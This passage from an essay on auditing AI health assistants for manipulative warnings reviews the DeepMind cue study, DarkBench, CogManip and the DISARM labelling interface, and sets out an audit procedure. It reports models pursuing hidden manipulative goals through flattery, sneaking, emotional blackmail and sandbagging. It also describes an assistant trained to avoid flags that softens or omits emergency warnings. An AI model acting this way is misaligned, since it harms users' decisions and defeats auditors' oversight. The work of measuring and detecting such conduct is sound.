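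Their definition of persuasion includes rational argument as well as manipulation, so even the plain painkiller warning is persuasion. Manipulation is narrower because it must be likely to impair a person's decision. Framing can be manipulative, but it isn't always. El-Sayed and colleagues list it as a mechanism of persuasion, with survival and mortality rates as the example, and say that only some ways of arranging information are manipulative. None of the eight cues in the DeepMind study covers framing, defaults or cherry-picking. An auditor who reports a rate of "persuasion" or "manipulation" should therefore state whether it includes framing.

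The definitions of individual cues matter just as much. An appeal to fear involves exaggeration or invention, so a true and proportionate warning does not qualify. The definition of false urgency has no such test, despite the cue's name. It covers pressing someone to act by "emphasising a limited timeframe", whether or not the time limit is real. Applied literally, the two definitions give these results:

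| Warning | Appeal to fear? | False urgency? |
|---|---|---|
| "This painkiller doubles your risk" | Probably not, since the ratio is correct | No |
| Patient's story beside the figures | Only if it makes the danger seem greater than it is | No |
| "Decide tonight" | Possibly | Yes |
| Plain figures with "Stop" preselected | No | No |
| "Your breathing is failing. Call an ambulance now" | No, if true | Yes |

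The count would miss the doubling and preselected versions but flag the emergency warning, which people most need. A sensible judge might excuse that warning because its urgency isn't false, but the definition doesn't require checking whether the urgency is false. The cue for sowing doubt has the same gap. It covers questioning the validity of information from other people or institutions, so an assistant could trigger it by correctly telling a user that a website gives the wrong dose.

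El-Sayed and colleagues' description of fearmongering is more useful in one respect, because it includes exaggerating minor dangers through repetition and treating isolated incidents as trends. An auditor could therefore object to an assistant that resends accurate bleeding figures every morning or presents one patient's haemorrhage as typical, even if every sentence is true.

Judging models are also less reliable on borderline cases. The DeepMind study's judge matched experts on 94.8 per cent of clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57.3 per cent of harder ones. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance, and agreed with lay raters no more often than chance. An honest but urgent warning is likely to be a hard case.

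### Benchmarks without human readers

Benchmarks let auditors compare many models without recruiting human participants. In DarkBench (2025), Esben Kran and colleagues gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to elicit six undesirable patterns, including flattery, attempts to keep users talking, and "sneaking" (changing a text's meaning while rewriting it). On average, the patterns appeared in 48 per cent of conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 per cent, and flattery the least, at 13 per cent. These models are now old, and none of the six categories covers fear or urgency. Sneaking is still relevant to warnings, because an assistant that shortens a drug leaflet can easily change how serious a side effect sounds.

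*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as planning a career or choosing a financial product. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and a version of the same model then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Four models averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, although people rate its general ability about as highly as theirs. Every model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the scores measure how models pursue such a goal rather than how they treat ordinary users.

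CogManip would probably penalise many good warnings. Its definition of false urgency mentions "groundless panic", but the accompanying scoring rule omits "groundless" and gives "must act immediately" as an example. The judge is also instructed not to give a score of 0 lightly, and to count even a seemingly neutral suggestion if the model planned it to influence the user.

The benchmark separately measures how well users resist manipulation, and it can count a change in how a user perceives risk as a loss of resistance. But a warning is supposed to change how people perceive risk. The benchmark could therefore count a user as manipulated for learning the true figures about the painkiller they had thought was harmless, which is the same mistake as banning any influence on beliefs.

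Yue and colleagues found that simulated users resisted much less when models used "emotional blackmail", which includes exploiting fear and guilt (a correlation of −0.81). In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt. The simulation's result was partly built into its instructions, which gave the simulated user a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted a weakness. The same judge also scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and its manipulation scores correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.46).

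Another result suggests that the benchmark can score caution as manipulation. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its emotional blackmail score fell by 1.03 points, but its score for "strategic sandbagging" (hiding an aim behind apparent neutrality) rose. The researchers suggest that the model may simply have been expressing itself more cautiously.

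### Labelling manipulation during a conversation

Auditors usually read conversations after they end. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulation as it happens. They recruited 488 people in the United States to ask for advice from an AI agent that secretly pursued a harmful objective. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might be talking to an agent that favoured risky investments.

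After the third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface, DISARM, tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden incentive behind it.

Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's position on a 100-point scale without the labels, but only 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78 per cent. With the labels, they also rated the agent as less ethical by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice fell by only 0.52 standard deviations. Of 1,927 replies from participants who saw the labels, 40.5 per cent showed no resistance, 28.4 per cent disputed the content of the advice, and only 4.6 per cent challenged the agent's motives.

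These effects are large, but an auditor can take only limited lessons from them because the labels came from the agent's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. An outside auditor has no access to such a plan, and an assistant that learned through training to frighten people may never write one down. When Smith and colleagues asked a language model to find the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators hardly more often than chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

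The agent was also manipulative in every conversation, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. An interface that made people ignore all advice would have done well on the main measure. Testing the interface on warnings would require a group whose assistant gives honest advice, some of it urgent, to see whether mistaken labels lead people to dismiss that advice.

### How false alarms distort an audit

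Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 warnings, of which 200 are manipulative. A judging model flags 90 per cent of the manipulative warnings and 5 per cent of the fair ones.

| Warnings | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 |
| Fair | 490 | 9,310 |
| All | 670 | 9,330 |

Only 27 per cent of the flagged warnings are manipulative. The judge flags 6.7 per cent of all warnings, more than three times the true rate of 2 per cent. An auditor who knows how often the judge errs can correct for this:

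true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2 per cent. If the DeepMind judge made errors at the same rates, the 8.8 per cent for the model with only a covert goal would fall to about 4.5 per cent, while the 30.3 per cent would hardly change. The real correction may be smaller, because the judge flagged only 1.9 per cent of Gemini's responses when it was simply helping simulated users reach a decision about policy. But discussions of rail funding rarely contain urgent warnings, so the false-alarm rate for a health assistant could be much higher.

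An average can also hide a high error rate for one kind of warning. Suppose 300 of the fair warnings concern real emergencies, and the judge flags 240 of them because they tell people to act immediately. It also flags 250 of the 9,500 less urgent fair warnings. The judge then wrongly flags 80 per cent of the emergency warnings and under 3 per cent of the rest. If the developer trains the assistant to avoid flags, the training will push it most strongly to soften its emergency warnings.

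Checking whether each warning is true and proportionate would remove most of these mistakes. Suppose 95 per cent of manipulative warnings and 10 per cent of fair ones fail this check, and auditors count a warning as manipulative only if it has a cue and also fails the check. If the errors are independent, 171 manipulative warnings and 49 fair ones remain, so 78 per cent of the warnings counted as manipulative are manipulative. This still misses the 20 manipulative warnings that the judge never flagged. A random sample of 500 unflagged warnings would contain about one of them, so auditors also need to search for specific faults such as missing starting risks and preselected options.

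### An audit procedure for warnings

The steps below draw on these studies. Nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Sample real conversations, with users' permission and identifying details removed. Simulated users are a poor substitute. In the DeepMind study, the share of Gemini's responses with cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent when it talked to simulated people under instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent when it had only a covert goal. The sample should include whole conversations, since a single message will not reveal nagging, and extra emergencies, because they are rare.

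2. Check truth and proportion before looking for cues. A reviewer with access to the risk data should record whether the facts are correct, whether the starting risk is there and whether important facts are missing. For urgent warnings, the reviewer should compare the harm from a delay with what the user could gain by waiting. Doing this first keeps a flag from colouring the reviewer's judgement.

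3. Count cues, and record whether each one was justified. "Urgent, with a real time limit" and "urgent, without one" should be separate categories. The list should also cover framing, selection and defaults, which the eight DeepMind cues leave out. Two people should label a sample independently, and the auditor should publish how often they agree with each other and with the judging model.

4. Vary the presentation while keeping the facts fixed. The auditor can ask the assistant to write the same warning under its usual instructions and again under an instruction to help the user understand the risk. If the first version is consistently more frightening or adds a deadline, the assistant's goal is probably affecting its wording. The auditor should then show both versions to randomly assigned readers, because a difference in wording may not change what anyone does.

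5. Measure belief and action separately, as in the invented trial of the painkiller warning. Readers should estimate the risk and explain what the harm involves, as well as make a decision.

6. Record missed and overly mild warnings as well as manipulative ones. The health assistant that noticed early signs of respiratory failure and advised waiting would have had a perfect score on a count of manipulative cues. Reviewers should therefore read conversations in which the assistant gave no warning and decide, from the user's description alone, whether it should have.

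The last step can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose an update cuts manipulative warnings from 200 to 100 in every 10,000 conversations but raises missed emergencies from 5 to 15. A cue count would show a large improvement. But the developer should withdraw the update if most of the manipulative warnings had frightened people into a needless call to a pharmacist, while each missed emergency left someone at home who needed an ambulance.
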